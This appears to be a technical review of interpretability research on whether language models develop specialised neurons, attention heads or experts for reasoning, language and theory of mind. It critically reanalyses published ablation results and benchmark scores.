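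Almost every parameter changes during training, but most change very little. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of parameters had a non-zero gradient at each step. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each change larger, most of the apparent sparsity in the updates disappeared.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning remains after Zhu and colleagues' correction, so reinforcement learning seems to make smaller changes. The changes that remain after rounding may be enough to match the results of ordinary training. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs while allowing only the visibly changed parameters to move. In one of them, the restricted model scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the ordinary one. However, they had to complete the ordinary run first to know which parameters to train.

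Changing a small share of a model's parameters can also change most of its neurons. A feed-forward neuron in LLaMA-3-8B takes 4,096 inputs, each with its own weight. If training visibly changed 20% of the weights, spread evenly, every neuron would have about 800 changed weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar share of changes in nearly all of a model's weight matrices, so their result gives no reason to think that reinforcement learning leaves most neurons unchanged.

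Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on different data, including mathematics, code and a broader mix. In one block, the sets of visibly changed parameters overlapped more than expected by chance, with a Jaccard index of 0.55 to 0.60 compared with 0.37 to 0.47. The researchers conclude that the pretrained model largely determines where reinforcement learning makes changes.

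This would count against the idea that mathematics and code training each build their own module. But rounding could produce some of the same overlap. Small changes are more likely to survive rounding in small weights, because neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together there, and all five runs started with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that precision alone can't explain the pattern, since training accumulates small changes in 32-bit format. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because they compared the models after rounding. An overlap test on 32-bit copies would be more informative.

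### Attention heads that appear in reasoning training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for new components directly by tracing circuits for competition mathematics in models, mostly from the Qwen family, before and after reasoning training. They call an attention head emergent if it belongs to the circuit after training but not before.

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added many emergent heads. About half had appeared by step 100, and most remained until the end of training. Training the same starting model with GRPO produced fewer emergent heads, which appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, though, GRPO eventually added many more heads, so the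 difference between the two methods may depend on the starting model.

To test whether such heads matter, Park and colleagues disabled about five to ten of them in two models that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by a stronger model. They also disabled heads that belonged only to the base model's circuit. The scores are percentages of correct answers on AIME and AMC, which are mathematics competitions, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

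| Model | Heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5 billion | emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5 billion | base model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7 billion | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7 billion | emergent reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7 billion | base model's heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

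The results give little support to the claim that the emergent heads are specialised for reasoning. In the smaller model, disabling them lowered all four scores, but disabling the base model's heads lowered two of the four by more. In the larger model, disabling the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. The AIME scores are also very noisy because each year's set has only 30 problems. The drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem, and the rise from 40.0 to 53.3 is four.

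A third comparison disabled heads from a circuit for trivia questions. This reduced every score of the smaller model to zero, which shows that losing a few important heads can ruin a model. Disabling about ten of the heads that emerged in supervised fine-tuning also lowered scores, often to near zero. Without a comparison with random heads, it isn't clear whether those heads are specialised for reasoning or needed to produce any coherent answer.

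Another problem is that the researchers found the heads by comparing the openings of the two models' answers. The reasoning model might begin "Okay, so I have this problem", and the baseline model "To determine the molecular". A head that helps produce the reasoning model's conversational style would therefore enter that model's circuit even if it had no part in solving the problem.

The definition of an emergent head also makes it hard to distinguish a new component from an existing one that has become stronger. Park and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring connections in each circuit. If the cut-off were 100 connections, a head whose best connection ranked 105th before training and 95th afterwards would count as emergent, although its role had barely changed. A fairer test would compare every head's score before and after training, including those outside the selected circuit.

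Their experiment on Qwen3-8B may be more informative about how a model can reason better without new components. Users can switch this model's step-by-step reasoning on or off. It scored 80% on AIME 2024 with reasoning on and 30% with it off, but the researchers found no heads that belonged only to the reasoning circuit. The parameters are the same in both modes, so the difference comes from how the model uses them, including the extra text it writes before answering. A large difference in reasoning scores between two models is therefore weak evidence that one has reasoning units and the other doesn't.

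### Testing every version of one model

None of these studies runs the same specialisation test on a base model, its instruction-tuned version and its reasoning-trained version. Prakash and colleagues come close, but they use only one task. Tsvilodub and colleagues had ten pairs of base and tuned models, but didn't report whether ablation affected base and tuned models differently. Park and colleagues followed reasoning training, but didn't test whether the emergent heads were less important for language or social tasks.

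OLMo 3 would suit such a comparison. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues note that it comes in Base, Instruct, Think and RL Zero versions, with 7 or 32 billion parameters. RL Zero goes from pretraining to reinforcement learning without a supervised stage, which would help separate the effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning. Researchers could find the neurons for social and formal tasks in the base model, disable them in every version, and then repeat this with neurons found in each later version. If later training only strengthens existing units, disabling the base model's neurons should still do the most damage. If it creates new ones, disabling neurons found in a later version should impair that version but have little effect on the base model, even on problems that both can solve.

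## How architecture affects specialisation in language models

Comparing versions of a single model can't show whether architecture affects which units a model develops, because the versions all share the same architecture. Some researchers have damaged the parameters that models use to answer theory of mind (ToM) questions and traced the effect to how models encode word order. Others have changed the design, by building separate modules into each block or by training neighbouring units to respond alike.

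### How rotary position encoding works

Attention needs information about word order, or a model could easily confuse "Anna saw Ben" with "Ben saw Anna". Most current open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which changes the queries and keys that attention compares. RoPE treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, pictures each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair rotates by ω per token, its contribution to the match between a query at position i and a key at position j is

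|q| × |k| × cos(α − β + (i − j) × ω)

where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows and α and β are their angles before rotation. The result depends on the distance between the tokens, i − j, and not on where in the text they are.

If both arrows have a length of 1 and start in the same direction, then with ω = 10° the contribution is 0.87 when the tokens are three apart and 0 when they are nine apart. Another pair might rotate by only 0.1° per token, so its contribution would hardly change over 50 tokens. Fast pairs help a model tell nearby positions apart, and slow pairs let it match tokens across long distances.

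### Parameters that matter for theory of mind questions

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that most affect models' answers to theory-of-mind (ToM) questions. They tested 14 models that use rotary position embedding (RoPE) and one that does not, Jamba-1.5-Mini. The RoPE models came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. The paper later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*.

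For each parameter, they calculated

sensitivity = average of (gradient of the loss)² over a set of ToM stories

Researchers selected the most sensitive parameters in each weight matrix, then excluded any that were also among the most sensitive for ordinary web text. They replaced each parameter still selected with the average of the unselected parameters in its matrix. The selected share was tiny; 0.001% of a model with 8 billion parameters is about 80,000.

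Changing the selected parameters lowered the average ToM score in all 14 RoPE models, by 11.7 percentage points on average, while changing the same number of random parameters had almost no effect. But the researchers tried changing 25 different shares of each model's parameters, from 0.0002% to 0.005%, and reported whichever lowered its ToM score the most, which exaggerates the typical damage. Random parameters are also a weak control. A stricter one would be parameters chosen in the same way for a difficult task that doesn't involve minds.

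The test includes two kinds of false-belief question and six kinds of control question, in which the character's belief is true, for example because the character looked inside a mislabelled bag or watched someone move the keys. The table gives changes in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Change, false-belief questions | Change, true-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
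| Average of the 14 RoPE models | −8.7 | −12.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | −31.0 | −6.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2.3 | −12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −37.5 | −10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −30.0 | −21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +19.3 | −6.6 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini (no RoPE) | +0.5 | +2.0 |

On average, false-belief scores fell less than true-belief scores, whereas they should have fallen more if these parameters served mainly to represent mistaken beliefs. This is partly because several models' false-belief scores were already too low to fall far. Three models do show the expected pattern, losing at least 30 points on false-belief questions and fewer on the controls.

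Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version have the same architecture but show opposite patterns. Training could explain this, but so could the method, since the share of parameters that Wu and colleagues reported for the base model was 15 times as large.

The damage also extended beyond ToM. The altered RoPE models became worse at repeating passages of up to 100 tokens, and most did worse on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Business ethics was among the subjects that declined most, while high school mathematics declined little or improved. In Llama-3-8B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose 21%, from 6.14 to 7.46, though Wu and colleagues call such changes marginal.

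### Whether the damage is to position encoding

Many of the sensitive parameters help compute queries and keys, and affect the rotating pairs with the strongest activity, so Wu and colleagues link the damage to RoPE. They argue that changing these parameters disrupts how the model represents position, which harms its understanding of the text.

The repetition test is weak evidence for this. It counts how many of the original tokens appear anywhere in the model's output, so a model could repeat every word in the wrong order and still get a perfect score.

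The researchers also examined attention sinks. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token of a text, which seems to absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The damage increased the average angle between queries and the first token's key from 66.5° to 69.2°. Together with small changes in the vectors' lengths, this lowered the match between the queries and the key by about a fifth. In one layer, more than 30% of the sinks moved.

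RoPE itself had changed that angle by only about 0.1°, so the attention sink seems to depend little on position. The damage may therefore be to attention in general rather than to position encoding, which would harm many tasks besides theory of mind.

The comparison with Jamba doesn't isolate the effect of RoPE. None of the shares that the researchers tried lowered Jamba's ToM score, but Jamba differs from the other models in more than position encoding. Most of its layers use Mamba, a different way of carrying information forward through a text, instead of attention. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare two transformers that differ only in how they encode position.

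Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs* describes the parameters as a small, specialised set for social reasoning. The results support "small" much better than "specialised". Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says in the same article that the patterns track positions and relationships between words, which fits the results better.

### Tracking people, objects and photographs

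Two studies also suggest that models use a general tracking mechanism to answer false-belief questions. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied three instruction-tuned models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models read stories in which two characters each fill a different container with a drink, and had to say what one character believes a container holds.

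The models seem to label each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. At the token for a drink, a model stores the labels of the character and container that go with it. To answer the question, it uses those labels to find the label of the right drink, such as "first drink", and then uses that label to retrieve the drink's name.

To test this, the researchers copied activity from one story into another. In the story that received the activity, beer came first and coffee second, and the right answer was coffee. In the story the activity came from, tea came first and was the right answer. Copying the final token's activity from layers after 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying it from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which was not the right answer to either story. The activity in those layers evidently represented something like "first drink" rather than a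 particular word.

Labels like these would work just as well for a story about boxes on a shelf. A further step, which looks more social, occurs when the text says that one character can see another. The model forms a label for that relationship and uses it to look up what the observed character did. But this could also be a general way of linking any source of information, such as a camera, to what it has recorded.

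In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, Sahin (2026) compared how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles a person's outdated belief and an outdated photograph. Sahin found that attention heads in the middle layers track whether an earlier representation still matches the world, and that these heads mattered for the answer in both cases. Other heads, in later layers, retrieved the answer.

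If other models work this way, the subtraction in the usual ToM localizer would cancel out a mechanism that serves both belief and photograph stories, leaving units that respond to some other difference between them. This could explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 98% of false-belief questions correctly in the first localizer experiment yet seemed to have no ToM units. But the evidence for shared attention heads comes from only one model, and the localizers measured the outputs of whole blocks rather than those of attention heads.

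### Four experts modelled on brain networks

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built the separation into the model instead of looking for it afterwards. Their model, MiCRo, replaces each transformer block with four copies, called experts. In every layer, a small network called a router sends each token to one expert. MiCRo therefore stores about four times as many block parameters as an ordinary model, but uses about the same number for each token. The team, which includes all four researchers from the first localizer experiment, presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

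The language, logic and social experts correspond to the brain's language, multiple demand (MD) and theory of mind (ToM) networks. The fourth, the world expert, corresponds to the default mode network, a set of brain regions active during rest, memory and imagination that also help people follow long stretches of a story.

Training had three stages:

1. The researchers trained the experts on 3,055 examples from 19 existing datasets. About a third involved mathematics, logic or physics, a third involved social situations, and a third involved knowledge of the world. OpenAI's o1 model wrote step-by-step answers for most of them. GPT-4o then assigned each phrase of an answer to one of the four experts, and that expert learned from it.
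2. They froze the rest of the model and trained the router on the same examples, without telling it which expert to choose.
3. They trained the whole model on Tülu 3, a general instruction-tuning set of 939,000 examples with no expert labels.

The researchers did this with five base models of up to 3 billion parameters. After training, the routers sent most arithmetic tokens to the logic expert and most tokens about social situations to the social expert. They also sent tokens to the language expert in early layers and to the other experts in later layers, although nothing in the training required this order. People had rated 1,000 short sentences for how much they concern mental states, and these ratings correlated with the router's preference for the social expert (r = 0.7).

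In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this division hardly changed during the third stage, probably because it reinforces itself. If the router already sends mathematics to the logic expert, that expert also gets most of the later training on mathematics.

### What happens without an expert

Removing the logic expert from the Llama versions of MiCRo greatly lowered their scores on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. Removing the language expert worsened performance on almost every task. On MMLU and BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several.

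None of these four benchmarks mainly tests social reasoning. The ablations therefore show that the models need the logic expert for mathematics, but they don't show that the models need the social expert for social reasoning. The evidence for the social expert's role comes from routing and from examples of steering, in which AlKhamissi and colleagues kept only the language expert and one other. Without the social expert, the model's replies became more analytical and less sympathetic.

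MiCRo also provides a test of the localizers, because the experimenters know where each specialisation should be. The MD localizer mostly selected units in the logic expert. The ToM localizer was less successful at finding the social expert, though it did better in the 3-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. The researchers suggest that a model may need to develop ToM before a localizer can find it, or that the localizer's ten pairs of stories may be too few. Since the ToM localizer had difficulty finding even a module trained on social material, its failure to find ToM units in ordinary models is weak evidence that those models have none.

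### Scores against matched models

The researchers compared MiCRo with two controls trained on the same amount of the same data. One was an ordinary model. The other had four experts per block, like MiCRo, but no labels assigning different material to each expert. The table gives average scores, calculated from the published results, on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and one other), MMLU and BBH.

| Base model | Ordinary model | Experts without labels | MiCRo |
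|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 12.2 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 18.1 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4 | 22.2 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.3 | 37.8 | 39.4 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues say that MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable models. This is broadly true of models with unlabelled experts, but the ordinary version of the largest model scored about two points higher than MiCRo. Most of that gap comes from MMLU (48.6 against 45.4) and BBH (44.1 against 42.0). The paper also reports higher MiCRo scores after removing an expert, but for MMLU and BBH the researchers chose which expert to remove, if any, by looking at the scores, so those gains are probably overstated.

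MiCRo is good evidence that a small amount of curated data can determine what each part of a model does. It used only 0.3% as many labelled examples as there were examples in the final stage, yet the division they established lasted. But this was possible because the architecture already had separate modules and the labels specified which module should learn from each phrase. Ordinary pretraining provides neither, so adding 3,000 social stories to an ordinary model's data might not produce any social units.

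### Ordinary mixtures of experts

Many newer language models are also mixtures of experts, but unlike in MiCRo, all tokens pass through the same attention part in each block, and a router then chooses among several feed-forward parts. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried their three training stages with this design too. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model specialised as intended, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model did not. Two smaller SmolLM2 models specialised only partly, and often used the language expert whatever the subject.

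In Llama-3.2-3B, tokens from different domains went to different experts when each expert had its own attention component, but not when the experts shared one. This is one of the few comparisons in which the architecture changes while the base model and training procedure stay the same. Perhaps shared attention mixes information from different domains before the router can separate them, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

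An ordinary mixture of experts doesn't start with labelled examples, so there is no strong reason to expect its experts to specialise in reasoning or social cognition. They might instead divide the work by natural language, by type of token, or in some way that is hard to describe. MiCRo can't show which of these is most common, because it has only four experts and was first trained on curated examples. Even if experts don't divide the work by subject, some of the many neurons within each expert could still be specialised.

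### Units arranged on a sheet

A brain has a physical layout, and neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar things. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, gave a transformer a similar layout. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which handles images, sound and text, and assigned every unit a place on one large two-dimensional sheet. They then continued training with

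total loss = task loss + 20 × spatial loss

spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between similarity and closeness)

Similarity is how strongly two units' activity rises and falls together across videos, and closeness is 1 / (1 + the distance between them on the sheet). The spatial loss is low when nearby units respond alike and distant ones don't. The task loss kept the model close to its original behaviour by training it to reproduce the original model's descriptions of 4,364 videos.

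The resulting model, Topo-Omni, had clusters of units that preferred faces, scenes, objects, written words, speech or voices. The researchers also used language, MD and ToM localizers, and measured selectivity with d′. This is the difference between a unit's average responses to two conditions, divided by the typical variation in its responses. If responses follow a normal distribution, d′ also determines the chance that a random item from the preferred condition produces a stronger response than a random control item.

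| Localizer | d′ | Chance of a stronger response |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.39 | 84% |
| Multiple demand | 0.54 | 65% |
| Theory of mind | 0.15 | 54% |

The theory-of-mind units respond almost the same way to belief questions and photograph questions, which fits Sahin's finding that the two can share a mechanism. The multiple-demand contrast is also poorly matched, because it compares arithmetic with questions about stories and may only select units that respond to numbers.

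Han and colleagues point out that the study didn't test whether the sets of units for different kinds of reasoning overlap, or whether the model needs them. When the researchers suppressed the most face-selective units in vision, the model's recognition of faces fell almost to zero, but its recognition of bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. They report no comparable intervention on the language, MD or ToM units.

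It is also unclear whether the spatial constraint creates any specialisation. A version of the model without it reproduced the responses of human visual regions about as well. The constraint may mainly move units that are already selective closer together. It could also make existing information easier to find. If two units each carry a mixture of the same two signals, the adjustable connections between the model's layers and the sheet could give each signal its own unit. A localizer would then find two selective units instead of none, although the model had learned nothing new.

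### Whether architecture explains the original differences

All ten models in the original reasoning and ToM tests are dense transformers, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. All ten also use RoPE. None has separate experts or a spatial constraint, the designs that most clearly affect specialisation, so these designs can't explain why the models differed.

The models differ in details such as the number and width of their layers and whether attention heads share keys. But Phi-3.5-Mini had the largest MD effect, and Microsoft built the small models in its family with a block structure similar to LLaMA-2's. The two LLaMA-2 models also had different results from each other. Since similar designs gave very different results, the cause seems to be data, training, size or noise rather than block design.

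Han and colleagues found similar overlap patterns in the six larger models they examined, which also suggests that small differences in design matter little. In the same study, GPT-2 separated language from the other domains but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Its poor performance on the reasoning tasks is a simpler explanation for this than its method of encoding position, which differs from that of the newer models. In experiments with small networks, varied data likewise mattered more than attention for learning an abstract rule.

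Architecture could still have a modest effect that these comparisons are too crude to detect. MiCRo's two kinds of expert gave similar results at 1 billion parameters but different results at 3 billion, so a design choice that makes little difference in a small model may matter in a larger one.

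## Whether specialisation goes with better benchmark scores

If keeping computations in separate neurons prevents interference, as Han and colleagues suggest, then models with more specialised neurons might also be better at the tasks. But specialised models could also score higher for an unrelated reason, such as better training data, or because researchers can find specialised neurons for a task only in models that are able to do it. Some evidence supports this last explanation, but the scores published alongside the main experiments show no clear link between specialisation and performance among capable models.

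The word "specialised" can also make the link look true by definition. According to *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026), researchers usually judge specialisation by a model's behaviour, such as how well it does on tasks in one domain. In that sense, a model specialised in mathematics must score well on mathematics. The question here is whether a model with separate neurons for mathematics also scores well on it.

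### GPT-2 and the ability to do the tasks

Han and colleagues ran their method on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) with all 46 tasks, to see whether the tasks would produce separate sets of neurons in a model that fails most of them.

GPT-2 got both versions of a problem right in 77% of language pairs, but in only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs. Guessing would give 25%. A model can score below that if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. For example, a model that picks "101" for both "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" gets only the first right, so it fails the pair. GPT-2 mostly failed in this way.

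Across all 46 tasks, GPT-2's within/cross ratio for neuron overlap was 2.67. The researchers then left out one domain at a time. The table also gives Cohen's d, which is the gap between the average within-domain and cross-domain overlaps divided by the typical variation between pairs of tasks. The last column is calculated from Han and colleagues' published averages for each domain in the six large models.

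| Tasks included | GPT-2, ratio | GPT-2, Cohen's d | Large models, approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.67 | 0.37 | 4.3 |
| All but language | 1.57 | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| All but formal | 4.10 | 0.47 | 3.7 |
| All but physical | 2.70 | 0.38 | 8 |
| All but social | 4.36 | 0.44 | 4.5 |

Without the language tasks, GPT-2 hardly separates the remaining domains (p = 0.05). This is the main evidence that a model needs to be able to reason before it has separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues also use it to argue that similar wording doesn't explain their results, since GPT-2 can represent the meanings of social and physical words but hardly separates the tasks.

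The other rows are less clear. When either the formal or the social tasks are left out, GPT-2's ratio is close to that of the large models. GPT-2 probably uses many of the same neurons for formal and social tasks, which would explain why its ratio is low only when both are included. Its d of 0.37 is more than half the lowest value among the large models, 0.68, although Han and colleagues call its effect an order of magnitude weaker than any large model's.

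GPT-2 also differs from the large models in ways other than ability. It is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller, several years older and trained on different data. It was not instruction-tuned, although many of the prompts include instructions, such as to reply with only the chosen statement. Any of these differences could affect how specialised its neurons become.

The method may also work poorly on a model that fails the task. Attribution patching roughly divides the change in the model's preference between the two versions of a problem among its neurons. Suppose GPT-2 prefers "101" to "102" by 3.0 for the first sum and by 2.9 for the second. The change is only 0.1, so the top-ranked neurons may rank highly largely by chance. The comparison is therefore better evidence that we can't find specialised reasoning neurons in a model that can't reason than that such a model has none.

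Following one model as it learns would avoid most of these differences. In the Pythia model that Li and Li trained, physics tasks showed almost no separation from other tasks, but its loss on them had fallen by only about 7% in 85 steps. Li and Li plan to test a model with 2.8 billion parameters and have set their criteria in advance. They will conclude that physics has crossed a threshold only if the loss falls steadily by more than 10%, the overlap between physics tasks then rises to more than 1.5 times its baseline, and the rise lasts at least five steps. They also recognise that the model might learn physics without developing separate neurons for it, which would show that ability doesn't guarantee specialisation.

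### How much a weak model can lose

Ablation has a similar problem, known as a floor effect. On a test with four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%, so a model that starts at 28% has only three points to lose. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 28% therefore means that the model can answer about 4% of the questions without guessing, while a score of 58.5% means that it can answer about 45%.

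The table applies this formula to the models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested for reasoning and theory of mind (ToM) units. For ToMi, it averages the scores on false-belief and true-belief questions. A model that always names the object's latest location gets 0% on false-belief questions and 100% on true-belief questions, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing.

| Model | MATH score | Estimated share known | Reasoning units reported | ToMi average | ToM units reported |
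|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.5 | 45% | no | 69.7 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8 | 32% | no | 70.6 | no |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 40.3 | 20% | yes | 68.5 | no |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.8 | 17% | no | 78.1 | yes (inferred) |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 16% | yes | 72.2 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 15% | no | 72.5 | yes |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.3 | 12% | no | 51.4 | no |
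| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 29.4 | 6% | yes | 66.0 | yes |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 28.0 | 4% | no | 51.8 | no |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 24.8 | 0% | no | 48.1 | no |

Models with apparent reasoning units were not better at mathematics. These three models averaged 35.4% on MATH, compared with 38.4% for the other seven, and did not include the two best models. Across all ten, the correlation between a model's intact score and the extra damage from disabling its reasoning units is almost exactly zero. Falcon had no mathematical ability to lose, so its result cannot show whether it has reasoning units.

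The models with apparent ToM units averaged 72.2% on ToMi, compared with 60.0% for the others, and included the three highest scorers. Falcon, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B all scored about 50% and had no apparent ToM units, which fits the idea that a model has to have the ability before it develops specialised units.

But a floor effect could produce the same pattern. The four models with apparent ToM units each lost 14 to 16 points on false-belief questions after ablation. LLaMA-3.2-3B scored only 10% on those questions before ablation, so it could not have lost that much. A model had to be fairly good at the test to show a large drop, so we would expect the models with large drops to score higher even if specialisation had nothing to do with ability.

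Even the average can mislead when differences are small. Falcon scored no better than chance on ToMi, yet disabling its ToM units lowered its average by 2.9 points more than disabling random units did. The same gap was 2.6 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best model on this test.

Measuring damage as a share of a model's margin above guessing would partly correct for floor effects, but it can change which model looks most specialised. Of the three models with apparent reasoning units, Phi lost the most points on MATH without them. It lost 8.2 points, while LLaMA-2-13B lost 3.9. But LLaMA-2-13B's loss was 89% of its margin above guessing, compared with 54% for Phi. The relative figure is also much less precise for weak models. LLaMA-2-13B started only 4.4 points above guessing, so an error of one point in its measured loss would change its relative loss by 23 percentage points.

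### Better models have more to lose

The language results are a better test because every model showed a clear effect. The published scores give a correlation of 0.56 between the intact models' average language scores and the extra damage from disabling language units rather than random ones. Better models seem to depend more on their language units, although with ten models this could be chance (p ≈ 0.10).

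Most of this correlation probably comes from how damage is measured. Models' scores after the ablation had almost no correlation with their original scores (r = −0.04). GPT2-XL fell from 71% to 58%, while LLaMA-2-13B fell from 76% to 37%. If disabling language units leaves good and bad models with similar scores on average, the good ones must lose more because they started higher. The correlation between scores and damage is therefore weak evidence that specialisation helps.

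Measures based on overlap or activity avoid this problem. Two of the studies of finished models used such measures, and neither suggests that more specialised models do better. Yu and colleagues could identify a prompt's category from module activity about equally well in all three sizes of Qwen model. Of the three models Armstrong and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the most strongly selective neurons and the lowest GSM8K score, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

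### The six larger models

Han and colleagues' six large models make a better comparison because all can do most of the tasks. Overlap is given as a percentage, and accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Model | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Loss within domains | Loss across domains | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 11.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 23.5 | 3.8 | – |
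| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 2.1 | – |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.9 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 26.4 | 2.1 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 2.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 25.8 | 2.3 | 46 |
| Mistral-Large-123B | 12.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 23.1 | 2.7 | – |

The ratio doesn't rise steadily with size. Mistral-Small and Llama-3.1 have the same ratio, although Llama-3.1 has nearly three times as many parameters. The rank correlation between size and ratio is only 0.03. The ratio seems to measure something consistent, since Mistral-Small and Llama-3.1 also show the weakest separation in the ablations and OLMo-2 shows the strongest.

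OLMo-2 has the highest ratio but passed the fewest tasks, 35 of 46. Qwen2.5-72B passed all 46 and has a ratio of only 4.1. The two ratios come from different sets of tasks, so this comparison doesn't establish that the more specialised model is less capable.

The choice of tasks can change the ratio substantially. Physical tasks share more neurons with other domains than any other kind of task does. If a typical large model failed all nine of them, its ratio would rise from about 4.3 to about 8, even though the neurons for the remaining tasks would not change. Failing five typical physical tasks would raise it to about 5.3. A weaker model can therefore look more specialised because it failed tasks that would have lowered its ratio. Whether this explains OLMo-2's high ratio depends on which 11 tasks it failed.

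A fairer comparison would use only the 29 tasks that all six models passed, but six models would still be too few to settle the question. A correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, and if the true correlation were 0.5, that would happen only about one time in six. The models also aren't six independent cases, because two are from the Qwen family and two are from Mistral.

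The models' scores may also be too similar to reveal a link. Average accuracy in each domain was between 81% and 85%, and the researchers measured overlap using only the problems that a model had solved. This restriction made sense for finding neurons, but it excludes the failures that would distinguish a better model from a worse one. Testing the link to performance would require many more models with a wide range of scores, a shared set of tasks for measuring overlap, and separate benchmarks for measuring ability. Han and colleagues leave the relationship between modularity and performance to future work.

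### Why ablation can't show that specialisation helps

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that specialisation improves performance. Training on more mathematics might raise a model's scores and also produce neurons for mathematics, without one causing the other. Or specialisation might develop because a model gets better at a task, as Li and Li propose.

Ablation gives causal evidence that a model depends on particular units, but not that specialisation improves its benchmark score. Suppose two models both score the right answer to an arithmetic problem 5 points above the wrong one. In model A, this margin comes from ten neurons that contribute 0.5 points each, and in model B it comes from 100 neurons that contribute 0.05 each. Disabling the ten most important neurons in each model reduces A's margin to zero, which leaves it at chance, but reduces B's only to 4.5, so B still answers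 correctly.

The experiment shows that A depends on a small set of neurons, and suggests that this dependence made A easier to damage. It doesn't show that concentrating the work in those neurons made A better at arithmetic, because both models answered correctly before the ablation.

Neurons that serve several tasks can also be important. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that stay highly active across tasks. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) searched for neurons that help or hinder a model on each of four tasks and found some shared between tasks. Changing these shared neurons had consistent effects across tasks. Strengthening the neurons for one task also sometimes improved performance on others, which would favour sharing neurons over separating them.

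The same study also found neurons that help with one task and harm another. Separate neurons could avoid this kind of conflict, which gives some support to the idea that specialisation could be useful. But the researchers adjusted neurons in finished models, and didn't test whether a model trained with fewer neurons shared between tasks would do better.

A direct test would have to vary how separate the neurons are while keeping model size, data and the amount of training the same. Researchers could train some copies of a model with a penalty for using the same neurons in different domains, and others with the opposite penalty or none, then compare the intact models' scores over several random seeds. The closest existing experiment is MiCRo, whose built-in experts did not consistently raise scores above those of an ordinary model trained on the same data. Han and colleagues cite MiCRo as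 a sign that modular organisation may have computational advantages, but the benefits they mention are preserved reasoning performance and a model that is easier to interpret and steer.

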